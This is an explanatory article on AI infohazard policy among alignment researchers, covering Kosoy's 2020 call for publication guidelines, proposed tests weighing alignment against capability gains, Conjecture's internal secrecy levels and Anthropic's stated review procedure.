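# AI Infohazard Policy Proposals and LessWrong Moderators' Guidance on Capabilities Posts

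## What is an AI infohazard, and what did Vanessa Kosoy ask for in 2020?

An infohazard, short for information hazard, is true information whose spread can cause harm, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. In artificial intelligence (AI), people mostly use the word for research results that would help someone build dangerous systems sooner. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their designers or humanity intend, want to finish that work before very powerful AI arrives, but some of their own findings could make it arrive sooner. Since 2020 they have debated what to do about this on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. On 21 September 2020, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy posted a short call for common rules there, titled "Needed: AI infohazard policy".

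### The word and its rivals

The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from the actual or potential spread of true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Three of the types it catalogues bear directly on research. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. The idea of using fission to make a bomb may be enough for a well-prepared engineer, and so may the news that somebody has already done it. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to a potent idea, even a published one, because this saves an adversary from having to find it among thousands of others. Bostrom added that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who notices it may infer that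 the idea is valuable.

The catalogue also lists "artificial intelligence hazard", meaning the threat from a program's own cognitive abilities. AI research that makes such a program possible belongs instead under "development hazard", where progress in a field of knowledge leads to new capabilities with bad consequences. Bostrom's example is the physicists whose basic research laid the foundations for the atomic bomb. He noted that such a risk does not make a development bad on balance, and he did not try to weigh the harms of information against its benefits. The paper therefore offers terms for discussing the publication problem but no test for deciding whether to publish in a particular case.

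An information hazard also need only carry a risk of harm. Convergence Analysis, a research group, wrote in *What are information hazards?* (February 2020) that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. Where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, the group preferred the term "potential information hazard", to avoid labelling all of biology an information hazard.

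On the forums, "infohazard" has a broad and a narrow sense. LessWrong's reference page, *Information Hazards*, defines it broadly enough to include garage cold fusion and ideas that cause great mental distress. The page's editors note that it is for discussing the phenomenon, not for posting actual hazards. The narrow sense is clearest in *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), an internal document of the AI alignment company Conjecture. It covers only direct infohazards about the capabilities of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, and excludes information that would merely embarrass the company.

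Work meant to make AI safer can easily be an infohazard in the narrow sense. Suppose a researcher wants a quiz-answering program to stop bluffing, and finds a way for it to estimate how likely each answer is to be right and look the answer up when the estimate is low. The program now misleads people less often, but it also gets more questions right, so a company that cares only about performance has good reason to copy the method. The result is capability-relevant, meaning it is likely to help someone build more powerful AI, whatever its author intended. The stakes are low for a quiz program, but Kosoy was concerned about much more important results that likewise improve both safety and capabilities.

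Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, objected to the broad use of "infohazard" in July 2022. He wanted to keep the word for information that people would rather not hear for their own sake, such as the ending of a novel they are halfway through. Reading the DNA sequence of smallpox doesn't harm the reader's mind, and a dangerous secret can even benefit the person who holds it, but such information harms others once many people know it. Yudkowsky feared that the slightly occult connotations of the first kind of information would carry over to the second. After suggestions from readers, he settled on "exfohazard" for information that harms the world when it spreads.

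Several commenters preferred to keep Bostrom's meaning of "infohazard". They said most people already used the word for the collective kind, and the personal kind could take a new name such as "cognitohazard". Another objection was that Bostrom's definition counts harm to any party, so a criminal's whereabouts are an information hazard from the criminal's point of view. A leader with something to hide could call it an infohazard, and listeners might assume that silence was in everybody's interest. Whichever word a writer uses, a policy has to specify who would be harmed, because the word alone does not.

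Both "infohazard" and "exfohazard" remained in use. Thane Ruthenis, a LessWrong writer, used "exfohazard" or "exfohazardous" in post titles in 2022 and 2023, and *Can knowledge hurt you?*, an explainer from February 2025, equates the term with Anders Sandberg's older category of "external information hazards". Conjecture, which posted its policy on LessWrong two weeks after Yudkowsky's objection, kept "infohazard", as did most of the discussion that followed from Kosoy's post, which predates the word "exfohazard".

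### How the two forums work

Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about better reasoning and decision-making. AI has been a major topic there from early on, partly because Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches AI risk. The nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure now runs both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, according to a December 2025 fundraising post by its head, Oliver Habryka. The post repeats an earlier estimate that LessWrong's ideas have clearly had a heavy influence on the leadership of at least four of five AI companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI. Because the post was written to raise money, it may overstate this influence. But if even a weaker version of the claim is true, a LessWrong post about a capability-relevant result could reach the people best placed to use it.

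The AI Alignment Forum opened in 2018 as a hub for established researchers. In 2021, its administrators said that some 50 to 100 members could post without review and promote other people's work to the forum, while non-members could submit work and wait for a decision. The LessWrong team maintains the forum, and an independent board with representatives from major alignment organisations oversees major decisions. According to the forum's *Welcome and FAQ*, the two sites share a codebase and a database, and every new post or comment on the Alignment Forum also appears automatically on LessWrong, where anyone can read it. Researchers therefore cannot use the forum to share a sensitive result with only a small expert audience.

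A post on LessWrong can be in one of several states, and they differ a great deal in how many people see it.

| State | Who decides | Who sees the post |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The author; moderators can also return a published post to this state | The author and anyone the author invites. Moderators can look, but say they almost never do except to help with a technical problem |
| Personal blogpost | Moderators, when they sort new posts | Visitors to the author's profile or the full archive, and readers who choose to show such posts on the homepage |
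| Frontpage | Moderators, if the author permits it | Everyone who opens the homepage |
| Curated | Moderators, who choose about three posts a week | Homepage readers and an email list of more than 30,000 subscribers (January 2025) |

Personal blogposts may be about anything. According to LessWrong's FAQ, a frontpage post should be broadly relevant to the site's interests, should not depend on recent events, and should try to explain rather than persuade. Moderators curate only frontpage posts. They recommend each curated post and email it to subscribers, more than half of whom typically open the email. Curating a post that is already public could still create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

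In what they call "extremely extreme and exceedingly severe cases", the moderators may decide that the site cannot display a post, and will then probably move it back to the author's drafts. They have no recent document that sets out a moderation philosophy for the whole site. Policy develops much like case law, with the moderators deciding each situation as it comes up and writing down their reasons.

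### What Kosoy asked for

Kosoy approached the subject as a researcher with results to publish. As of June 2025, the LessWrong profile page *Vanessa Kosoy* listed Kosoy as research lead at CORAL and director of AI research at ALTER, both alignment organisations, and as a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel. Kosoy's research is mathematical and belongs to what Kosoy calls the learning-theoretic agenda, which tries to base alignment on a theory of how agents learn.

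In a September 2020 post, Kosoy argued that if AI is dangerous, research into AI may be dangerous too. This includes alignment research, which occasionally produces results with significant implications for capabilities. Kosoy wanted guidelines on which results researchers should publish and what they should do with the rest.

Kosoy considered it unreasonable to expect every researcher to work this out alone. A good answer requires both technical knowledge of AI and some understanding of how research progresses, drawn from the historical record or other methods. This includes understanding how soon others would find the same thing, or how much one published idea speeds up the next. Someone who is good at proving theorems about learning agents may not understand this.

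Organisations might already have had internal policies, but as far as Kosoy knew, they did not share them or discuss them with one another, except perhaps privately. Kosoy thought coordination could be important even if each organisation's policy was sensible on its own, because of the need to avoid bad Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no party can do better by changing only its own behaviour. It can still be bad for everyone. For example, two groups might each hold back useful safety results because the other does. Both would gain if both shared, but the first to share would give something away and get nothing in return, so a private policy cannot solve the problem, however well made it is. Kosoy therefore called for a public debate within the alignment community, leading to a consensus that people could revise over time or, failing that, to a reasonable spectrum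 of possible policies.

Four considerations followed, which any policy should take into account.

The first concerns timelines, meaning how long it will take until very powerful AI exists. A result that shortens timelines may still be worth publishing if it improves the distribution of outcomes. A researcher therefore has to compare the whole range of likely futures with and without publication, not just ask whether publication would speed up AI.

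Kosoy then wrote that researchers should usually not begin work that would end in an unpublishable result. The rule has exceptions, because the implications sometimes become clear only later, and because dangerous knowledge can do more good than harm as long as it stays contained. The second opening question needs an answer because these exceptions mean that even careful people will sometimes have results they cannot release.

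The third consideration is the phase of AI development, which Kosoy described in terms borrowed from chess. In the "midgame", no single group is likely to reach safe AGI by itself, so safety is a broad collective effort, and Kosoy expected that most results should be published. In the "endgame", one particular group might become likely to finish alone, and the incentives for secrecy grow stronger. Kosoy did not explain why, but presumably a group that hides its work in the midgame mostly deprives the people it depends on. Near the end, it needs them less, and a leak might let a less careful rival finish first. The argument lacks a way to tell which phase it is. A group that wrongly believes it is close to finishing would have reason to stop publishing while everyone else still relied on its contributions. Kosoy also described the incentives without saying that groups should always follow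 them.

Finally, a policy should work even in rare, extreme situations, since those may have especially large consequences. Guidelines that handle most papers well could still be poor if they fail in those situations.

Kosoy then said that a policy would need criteria for deciding whether to publish a result, and good channels through which researchers could ask for advice. It would also need to tell people how to decide what to do with a potentially dangerous result, including whether to circulate it in a narrow circle (and which one) and whether to run experiments in secret (and what kind).

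Beyond publication, Kosoy also asked what precautions are reasonable when somebody tests a new AI algorithm. Some would be technical, such as using only particular datasets or simulated environments, or limiting the computing power. Others would be procedural, chiefly whom to call in to advise or decide. Kosoy expected several tiers of precaution, chosen according to an estimate of the algorithm's potential, and guidelines for making that estimate. Estimating the potential is difficult because the researcher needs to do it before running the test that would best inform it.

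The post offers no answers to these questions. Kosoy said the aim was to start a debate and did not claim to have good solutions. In the comments, readers proposed tests for publication and disagreed over who should help write the rules. One reader pointed to earlier posts on information hazards, but Kosoy, after skimming them, thought they stopped short of concrete guidelines and procedures. Kosoy also clarified that the rules were for alignment researchers, beginning with Kosoy, to follow voluntarily. Kosoy wanted to withhold dangerous results from the wider community of AI researchers more than from the general public, because Kosoy believed that most of what that community did was actively harmful.

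Kosoy was one of the outside readers whom Conjecture thanked for feedback on its July 2022 infohazard policy. That November, another LessWrong user, Roman Leventov, asked the forum what its best current infohazard policy for AGI safety research was.

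## How should a researcher decide whether a result is safe to publish?

When Kosoy asked for criteria in 2020, one reader doubted that anybody could write useful ones in advance. Kosoy answered in the comments with a rule of thumb. Researchers would start from a list of the ingredients still missing for transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society) and revise it as the field advances. They would then grade each new result on three scales.

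| Scale | Grades, from least to most dangerous |
|---|---|
| Progress towards a missing ingredient | Useful, but plainly not enough to supply it; possibly enough; quite likely the whole solution |
| Concreteness | Abstract idea; impractical method; practical method |
| Originality | Combination of ideas in the field; improvement on an idea in the field; application of an idea from outside it; completely out of the blue |

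The quiz program that looks up answers when it is unsure, for example, is a practical method, so it gets the top grade for concreteness. Its other grades are low because it improves on familiar ideas and clearly does not supply a whole missing ingredient. Kosoy gave no cut-off and no formula for combining the grades, so harder comparisons remain open, such as whether an abstract idea that might be a full solution is more dangerous than a working method that solves a small part of the problem.

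Kosoy also worried that the list of missing ingredients might itself be an infohazard, presumably because other AI researchers could use it to decide what to work on. Keeping the guidelines secret would avoid this but make them much harder to debate and spread. In another thread, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes described a private version, in which a researcher works out the whole path to AGI without telling anyone or writing it down, then withholds anything that lies on that path. Byrnes admitted that this is easier said than done. It also gives up the shared standard Kosoy wanted, since researchers with different private lists will publish different things and can't check each other's reasoning.

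### Comparing alignment with capability

Another commenter under Kosoy's post proposed a test that needs no list. Suppose that somebody builds AGI once the world has accumulated *C* units of capability, and that it is safe only if the world has accumulated enough units of alignment by then. Everyone else produces *R* units of alignment for each unit of capability, so alignment stands at *R* × *C* when AGI arrives. If a researcher publishes a paper that adds *a* units of alignment and *c* units of capability, AGI arrives sooner, because others need to supply only *C* − *c* units of capability, and they produce only *R* × (*C* − *c*) units of alignment in doing so. Total alignment is then *R* × *C* + (*a* − *R* × *c*), which is more than *R* × *C* only if *a*/*c* is greater than *R*. The researcher should therefore publish only if the paper's ratio of alignment to capability is higher than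 that of everyone else's research combined.

This reasoning assumes that alignment and capability can be added up like quantities, whatever kind of research they come from. It also assumes that the paper is small, that nobody can know where the thresholds lie, and that other research will continue at a predictable ratio of alignment to capability. Research on better computer chips counts as capability research, which lowers the world's ratio. A commenter in a later discussion pointed out that almost any work with some alignment in it would then pass, and was not sure that this made a good rule.

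Kosoy accepted the conclusion for a single result but not for a researcher who publishes regularly. Suppose most of a researcher's results are far better than the world's average, and one is only slightly better. The following numbers are invented.

| | Alignment | Capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the world | 10 | 100 | 0.10 |
| The researcher's nine usual results | 9 | 18 | 0.50 |
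| World and usual results together | 19 | 118 | 0.161 |
| The odd result | 0.6 | 5 | 0.12 |
| Everything, if the researcher publishes the odd result | 19.6 | 123 | 0.159 |

The odd result passes the test because its ratio of alignment to capability, 0.12, is higher than the world's 0.10. Yet publishing it lowers the overall ratio from 0.161 to 0.159. Its five units of capability bring AGI closer, and in the lost time the world and the researcher would together have produced about 0.8 units of alignment, more than the 0.6 the result supplies. Kosoy noted that the researcher could fix the test by counting their own work in the average, but this makes the test confusingly circular, since the average then depends on what the researcher decides to publish.

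Kosoy also objected that the simple model, in which publishing a result with exactly the average ratio affects only timing, leaves out luck. If the world's research follows a random walk whose average direction leads to failure, success depends on chance moving it in a better direction before AGI arrives. Publishing an average result would then do harm, because it moves the world further toward failure and leaves less opportunity for such luck.

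In the later discussion, one commenter suggested that a result should solve a larger fraction of the remaining alignment problem than of the remaining capability problem. If 500 units of alignment and 1,000 of capability remain, a paper that adds 1 unit of alignment and 5 of capability solves 0.2% of the alignment problem and 0.5% of the capability problem. It fails this version even though its ratio of alignment to capability, 0.20, is twice the world's. If all research met this stricter standard, alignment would be solved first. None of these versions includes a way to put a number on an actual theorem or experiment, and the same commenter said that this was the missing part.

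### Between secrecy and publicity

The reader who doubted advance criteria argued that novel insights are almost by definition unexpected, so a policy written beforehand is unlikely to have the right category for them. The reader thought that judging the details of each result should work better. The reader also thought that researchers had more choices than full secrecy and full publication, and used the hydrogen bomb to explain why.

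In 1979, the US Department of Energy went to court to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article by the activist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced most of it together from accessible sources, including drawings in the *Encyclopedia Americana*. The government's case weakened when it emerged that a students' encyclopedia had already printed some of the supposed secrets. Trying to censor the article also suggested to outsiders that it was at least partly right. A reader could conclude that keeping a secret depends largely on nobody suspecting it exists.

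The reader thought a published result could go unnoticed more easily in AI research than in bomb design, because there are too many AI papers for anyone to read them all. Many are hardly ever cited. A researcher with a moderately worrying result could aim for the same obscurity by publishing under a pseudonym, or under their own name without advertising the paper. Fewer people would then work on the topic, so it would be less likely that one of them finds the dangerous next step, and the researcher could get to know the people working on it.

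One reply warned that a new method for comparing writing styles might expose many pseudonyms at once, and that the attempt to hide would draw attention to the work. Publishing quietly under a real name avoids this risk. Another reply pointed out that OpenAI had already used a middle option by releasing its language model GPT-2 in phases.

A separate forum post on privacy for alignment theorists relied even more on obscurity. Its author argued that, by default, nobody cares about a theoretical idea. Most ideas do not work in practice, and turning one into something useful takes months, so people who build AI systems wait for an impressive demonstration or an author with a strong reputation. Theorists could therefore mostly publish freely if they avoided impressive demonstrations, were not well known outside alignment, and had nothing that would directly advance capabilities by a lot. But the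 author added that a researcher who relies on being ignored has to stay uninteresting later, because people go back and read a famous author's old papers.

Byrnes replied that the people to worry about are the few pioneers looking for the next big idea, who will search obscure literature because they know what they need. The author was largely persuaded. Another commenter thought the approach was self-defeating because alignment work that nobody notices will not help anyone build safe AI. A third feared that a researcher might publish 95% of a dangerous insight in harmless-looking pieces before recognising the whole. The author guessed, without offering data, that this would shorten the time until somebody else used the idea by only about 10%.

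Obscurity also protects a result less than it did in 2020, because a language model can search thousands of papers that no person would read.

### Leake's call to stop publishing

In May 2024, Tamsin Leake, another alignment researcher, asked people on LessWrong to stop publishing ideas, insights and research about AI, and to share them only in private with trusted alignment researchers. Leake thinks an aligned superintelligence is much harder to build than an unaligned one, and that far more people and money go into AI capabilities than into alignment. In Leake's view, alignment also needs more steps that must happen in sequence, so it benefits more from extra time. Leake therefore expects that an idea that helps both kinds of work will usually help capabilities more.

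Leake anticipated several objections, arguing that an idea that is already public can still do more harm if more people think about it, that calling it dangerous tells readers it is powerful, and that even a small effect in the wrong direction is harmful. Leake said that no infrastructure existed for sharing research privately and suggested that researchers keep such work to themselves. Leake was less absolute in the comments, explaining that the aim was to make people weigh a decision that many made by default. Leake also thought that work on which goals to give an AI was generally safer to publish than work on how to make an AI pursue them.

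The top commenter called Leake's proposal undignified. The commenter agreed that some information should stay private, but argued that nobody can think about aligning AI without thinking about AI, and that the best people cannot do their best thinking in "conditions of paranoid secrecy". The commenter had recently studied deep learning and posted about it, and believed that both they and their readers would now make better decisions. They also asked where Leake would draw the line, since music generators and models of animal vision are AI research too. The LessWrong moderator Oliver Habryka replied, defending part of Leake's reasoning.

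Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, questioned how much harm publication does, though Gao supported some caution and excluded people who work directly on capabilities from the argument. Gao argued that ideas that help capabilities a lot are hard to find, and that most AI papers make no real progress. Even someone with a correct idea will struggle to convince others without a strong reputation, because everyone has their own plan for AGI. The valuable part is knowing which ideas are correct, which takes experiments. Gao thought that fear of speaking already harmed alignment research, and that fear of even thinking about capabilities harmed it more.

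A commenter who agreed with Gao added that the history of deep learning is full of brilliant insights that turned out to be useless, and of successful methods whose inventors misunderstood why they worked. The commenter would still reconsider publishing a cheap training trick, or a way to use chips more efficiently, if the researcher had confirmed in experiments that it worked. This rule is easier to apply than a ban on publishing any AI ideas, but it depends on the researcher noticing that an alignment project has produced such a trick.

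Another reply compared the sizes of the two fields. If at least ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, and they are equally able, then moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up capabilities by less than 10%. A ban on publishing that slowed safety work by half would then do far more harm than good. The 50% figure is an assumption, and the argument relies on averages. A critic replied that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an alignment technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, had turned OpenAI's text predictors into a very useful product. The person who had made the calculation was sceptical of this example. If the critic is right, a single technique could outweigh many harmless papers, and an average would not show this.

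### Beren's four conditions and Byrnes's reply

Beren, a researcher who had worked at Conjecture, took a position close to Gao's in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023). The essay is an argument against overuse of the label rather than against the concept. Beren accepted that a completely new technique that made training 100 times faster should generally stay secret. For anything else, a researcher should call an idea an infohazard only with strong empirical evidence on four points:

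- It advances capabilities more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.
- It works on real systems at scale.
- The field does not already know it.
- It has no particular value for safety.

The bar is this high mainly because secrecy prevents feedback. Someone who keeps an idea secret never hears that it is wrong or that others have already tried it, and often does not search the literature, because checking an idea that nobody will pursue seems pointless. Beren had repeatedly heard people describe a "super infohazardous" idea and later found that it had been public for years, with mixed results. An idea may also be missing from the literature because doctoral students tried it, failed and published nothing. Claiming to hold dangerous knowledge also brings status, and nobody can disprove the claim. In an organisation, leaders can use the same claim to avoid explaining their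 decisions.

These are one person's observations, but a researcher can check for the bias they describe. A literature search takes some time but discloses nothing to anyone, so it should come before any decision to keep a result secret.

Byrnes accepted that the conditions might have helped where Beren worked, but objected to them as a general rule. A researcher has to decide what to say, to whom and in what form, rather than just whether an idea is an infohazard. Probably nobody will listen to an unknown person who correctly names the next big change in AI, but a prominent scientist who says the same in a keynote, or someone who releases code that others can run immediately, may have a large effect.

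Byrnes, who expects transformative AI to need new paradigms, also thought the requirement of success at scale was wrong. Early rockets performed worse than aeroplanes, and for a long time did not work at all because parts such as the fuel were missing. Inventing the fuel was important progress, even though it would not have made any aeroplane faster. Byrnes fears that theoretical neuroscience is now producing similar missing parts for transformative AI, in models that do nothing impressive on their own.

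Byrnes also would not release an idea merely because it has some value for safety. If capabilities researchers will probably find and publish it before transformative AI arrives, an alignment researcher can wait for them and work on something else. Alignment researchers then get the idea anyway, and if it was wrong, little is lost. Waiting makes less sense when the alignment work is urgent and nothing else can replace it. It is also hard in any field to guess when others will make a discovery.

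### Do published ideas still reach the strongest models?

Gao and Byrnes partly disagree about how AI improves, and a later study bears on this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines how better methods reduced the computing power needed to train language models. The researchers changed one component of a small model at a time and measured how much computing power the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. On a logarithmic scale, two developments explained 88% of the gains that the researchers could reconstruct up to 2023. These were the switch from older networks to the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, and a better rule for dividing computing power between model size and the amount of training data.

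This supports Gao's view that most ideas help little, but also shows how much a rare one can matter. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about eightfold at a modest performance level to 29-fold at a more demanding one. A researcher who tries an idea only on a small machine may therefore badly underestimate it. This is a problem for any test that waits for evidence at scale. The models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for large systems are extrapolations.

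*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations in pretraining, the main stage of training, that were used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Both were among the best open models when they came out in 2024. Of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3, 12 came from outside DeepSeek. Barnett also estimated that a limit of eight H100 chips, a powerful but widely used type, would have ruled out only about half of the 36. Good ideas did not always need a large laboratory, and companies adopted them from published work.

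But "outside DeepSeek" includes other large companies, so the count does not show how often an independent researcher's idea is adopted. Barnett also left out closed models, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything after pretraining, including RLHF, the most disputed case in the argument over Leake's post. The evidence is somewhat reassuring for a theorist with an untested idea, but much less so for someone with a cheap, working method that a company could copy from the paper.

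## Who should review a risky result, and by what procedure?

A researcher with an inexpensive, working method may apply all these tests honestly and still get the answer wrong. Other people may find the same method, and if one of them publishes it, it is out even if everyone else withheld it. Writers on information hazards call this the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each release something, the person who most underestimates the harm decides for everyone. Review by other people can reduce this problem but not remove it.

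### Why a second opinion helps

Suppose ten researchers each find the same harmful result, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. The chance that all ten hold it back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes it is about 65%.

Suppose that each researcher first asks three independent judges, who are no wiser than the researcher, and follows the majority. The harmful result passes only if at least two judges are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The chance that at least one of the ten researchers publishes falls to about 25%. If all ten took the result to the same panel and accepted its single verdict, the chance would be 2.8%.

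These figures hold only if the judges' errors are independent. Three judges who share a wrong assumption about how AI advances will tend to make the same errors, and in the extreme case the vote leaves the error rate at 10%.

In a comment on Kosoy's 2020 post, the reader who had suggested publishing some results quietly also thought the one essential rule for any policy was to talk to a few senior colleagues before deciding. The reader saw that this would only move the problem, since the organisation with the laxest standards, rather than the person, would then decide for everyone. Organisations would also have a reason to become defensive about sharing their work, including work that others need for safety.

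Each reviewer is one more person who knows about the risky result. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing about biology on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that telling one key researcher can sometimes bring almost all the benefits of sharing an idea while avoiding most of the risk. A researcher could choose reviewers on the same principle, starting with people who could also use the result for safety.

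### Binding rules or voluntary guidance

One commenter who supported Kosoy's proposal disliked the word "policy" and preferred "AI infohazard guidance, options, and resources". The commenter argued that the forum's moderators could enforce a policy on their own site, but authors who rejected it would publish elsewhere, so alignment researchers had to trust each other. The commenter had been improvising with their own posts and wanted help rather than rules. A further comment suggested a page of resources, including a list of trusted people willing to discuss a risky result in confidence.

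Kosoy replied that the policy would be entirely voluntary, since nobody could enforce it. At most there could be "soft enforcement", in which people who pledged to follow the rules would be trusted somewhat more. Those who earned enough trust might then learn about unpublished results and take part in decisions. This would reward careful researchers for keeping their results private, but it would have little influence on a researcher who did not want access to other people's unpublished results. It would also be hard to check whether someone was keeping the pledge.

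Another commenter objected that alignment researchers were proposing to agree among themselves on what to withhold, although much of the discussion was about the wider machine-learning community's work. The commenter thought it unwise to do this without that community's input, and warned that guidelines imposed from outside make people defensive. Kosoy answered that the rules were meant to keep dangerous results from that same community, which did not share alignment researchers' assumptions about AI risk and would not accept such rules. Kosoy considered writing guidelines that everyone could accept a different task and left it to other people.

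Kosoy's answer is a good reason not to show individual results to outsiders, but a weaker reason not to consult them about the rules, since that need not reveal any result. Reviewers who all come from the alignment community are more likely to share the same mistaken assumptions, and a vote helps least when they do.

### How Conjecture's policy worked

The most detailed written procedure is Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, posted on 29 July 2022. Connor Leahy, the company's chief executive, had earlier explained on LessWrong why it would not publish by default. His team had found dangerous information difficult to contain at EleutherAI, an open community of AI researchers. Leahy wanted people to share information on purpose rather than by habit, because nobody can take it back, but he did not want to make publishing as hard as possible.

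Conjecture also gave a numerical reason for restricting information inside the company. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all its secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 21%. Even at 99% each, it is 74%. The company therefore sorted its projects into three levels.

| Level | Who may know about the project | What it takes to open it further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Every project member and the infohazard coordinator agree to make it private |
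| Private | Named groups, such as all of Conjecture or another alignment organisation | Every project member agrees to make it public, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approves |
| Public | Anyone | Nothing, though staff should still use discretion |

The infohazard coordinator, a role that Leahy held, knew about every secret and private project. At the start of a project, the coordinator and the project leader discussed what information it covered, where that information already existed in writing, who knew it and who needed to know it. They then chose a secrecy level. Anyone could ask to start a project as secret, and the coordinator had to give a good reason to refuse. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities was to begin as secret.

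A member of a secret project who wanted to let another person in first spoke to the project leader and then told all the other members, who could object. If anyone objected, the coordinator decided. The coordinator could also veto a newcomer nobody had objected to, but was supposed to do so only on the basis of private information. The project's access document recorded who knew the secret and which details they could discuss more widely. Staff were to share secret and private information by word of mouth where possible, because messages and documents leave traces.

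The policy also lists five things that staff should presume to be infohazards:

- Code that trains networks faster.
- A new technique that does so.
- A specific new theory that leads to such techniques.
- The fact that Conjecture has used a published technique to train networks faster.
- The fact that Conjecture is interested in using one.

The last two items contain no new technical knowledge. Conjecture included them because they would draw attention to a method that works, which Bostrom called an attention hazard.

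Requiring every project member to agree gives strong protection against the unilateralist's curse, but it makes the team more likely to block harmless projects. If each of five members has an independent 10% chance of judging a harmless project dangerous, at least one will block it 41% of the time. The outside reviewers can only add to the delay. In July 2022 Conjecture was still recruiting them, and it named Yudkowsky and three other alignment researchers among the people it was considering.

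The coordinator also decided whether a leak was deliberate, and anyone who leaked a secret on purpose would lose their job. Conjecture tried to limit this power by letting everyone who already knew the secret see how the coordinator reached the verdict. If the coordinator was the suspect, a named deputy would judge the case. Staff who reported honest mistakes would normally keep their jobs, because the company wanted to hear about leaks quickly.

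Roman Leventov, who asked the forum in November 2022 for its best current policy, complained that Conjecture's policy gives a process but no test. The complaint is largely fair, because the five examples cover only the obvious cases and the rule about projects that could "conceivably" help capabilities would cover much alignment research. In one of its practice scenarios, Conjecture softened this rule by letting staff freely discuss an idea that helps alignment and has only a small chance of improving capabilities. It did not quantify "small", and told staff who were unsure to ask the project leader or the coordinator. The company planned to write better guidelines after trying the policy for some months.

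Conjecture designed these rules to prevent accidental leaks, not to stop spies. A commenter on the forum post *publishing alignment research and infohazards* doubted that any private site for sharing such results could keep out a determined government. Researchers would then be hiding their results from everyone except the most capable and dangerous organisations. This objection is stronger against a site shared by a whole field than against a project with five members, but it applies to any long list of reviewers.

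It is unclear whether Conjecture's policy is still in force. Even if it is, the 2022 text may no longer match the company's practice, because Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter.

### Anthropic's formal review

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review for AI laboratories by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, points out that an organisation has to make decisions about sharing its models as well as its findings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has disclosed much less than Conjecture about how it makes such decisions. The main evidence of its process is a comment on the LessWrong version of *Core views on AI safety*, an essay Anthropic published on 8 March 2023.

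A reader asked how Anthropic decides what to publish. The essay had divided the company's work into types and suggested that it generally published everything except capabilities research. The reader thought that some safety research was also too risky to publish, and gave the example of Hyena, a network design that a Stanford group had just released. Hyena was meant to rival the Transformer while needing less computing power on long texts. The group cited several results from research on the inner workings of Transformers, including Anthropic's, and said that progress in that field had made its work possible. Researchers had published those results to make AI easier to understand, but the results soon helped the group design a more efficient model.

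An Anthropic representative, whom the reader addressed as Chris, replied that the company did not treat any research area as automatically safe to publish. It weighed each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and it had "a formal infohazard review procedure" for difficult cases. Chris thought it would be irresponsible to explain in detail what the company considered safe.

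This establishes that Anthropic said it had a procedure in 2023. It doesn't establish who the reviewers are, whether they can block a paper, or how often they have done so. Keeping the criteria secret is easier to justify than keeping these details secret, because a competitor could be guided by a list of dangerous topics but not by the number of reviewers.

In a later LessWrong discussion about Anthropic's internal rules for reporting safety violations, a critic expected the infohazard policy to be good but was not confident, and wanted to see a redacted version. An Anthropic employee had argued that preparing internal documents in general for release takes time and that readers may seize on a misinterpretation. The critic partly accepted this and suggested that an outside auditor could read such policies and publish a verdict. These objections would apply much less to an audit, because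 the document itself would stay private.

### Secrets told in confidence

Review requires people to tell each other about dangerous ideas, and they may disagree about the danger. In *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* (2023), Thane Ruthenis proposed that if one alignment researcher tells another something they consider dangerous to spread, the listener should not spread it, even if the listener finds the reasons absurd.

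Ruthenis's argument does not depend on whose view of AI risk is right. Alignment researchers disagree widely about how AI could go wrong, and the most accurate view may look unconvincing to nearly everyone who doesn't hold it. If people feel free to repeat whatever seems harmless to them, the dangerous information will eventually leak, or researchers will stop talking to anyone who disagrees with them.

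Without a limit, such a rule would let anyone stop you from discussing something you already know, such as the existence of birds, by declaring it a dangerous secret. Ruthenis therefore added that you may speak if you already knew the information, or if your own research later leads you to it.

One reader thought the rule gave outsiders a veto. Suppose Alice describes her research to you, and Bob, who has nothing to do with it, thinks it is dangerous. The reader thought it would be terrible if Bob's opinion could silence you. Another commenter explained that only the judgement of the person who told you counts, and Ruthenis confirmed this. The reader then restated the rule more precisely, saying that if someone who considers an idea dangerous tells you about it, you must not share it until the date you would have learned it without being told by such a person. So if Alice tells you such an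 idea in March, and you would have found it yourself in June, you may talk about it from June.

The reader accepted this version but thought it added little to the ordinary rule that you keep a secret when asked to. One reply was that people treat dangerous ideas differently from personal secrets. They may think secrecy about an AI idea is justified only if the danger is real, and feel free to repeat the idea once they decide it isn't dangerous.

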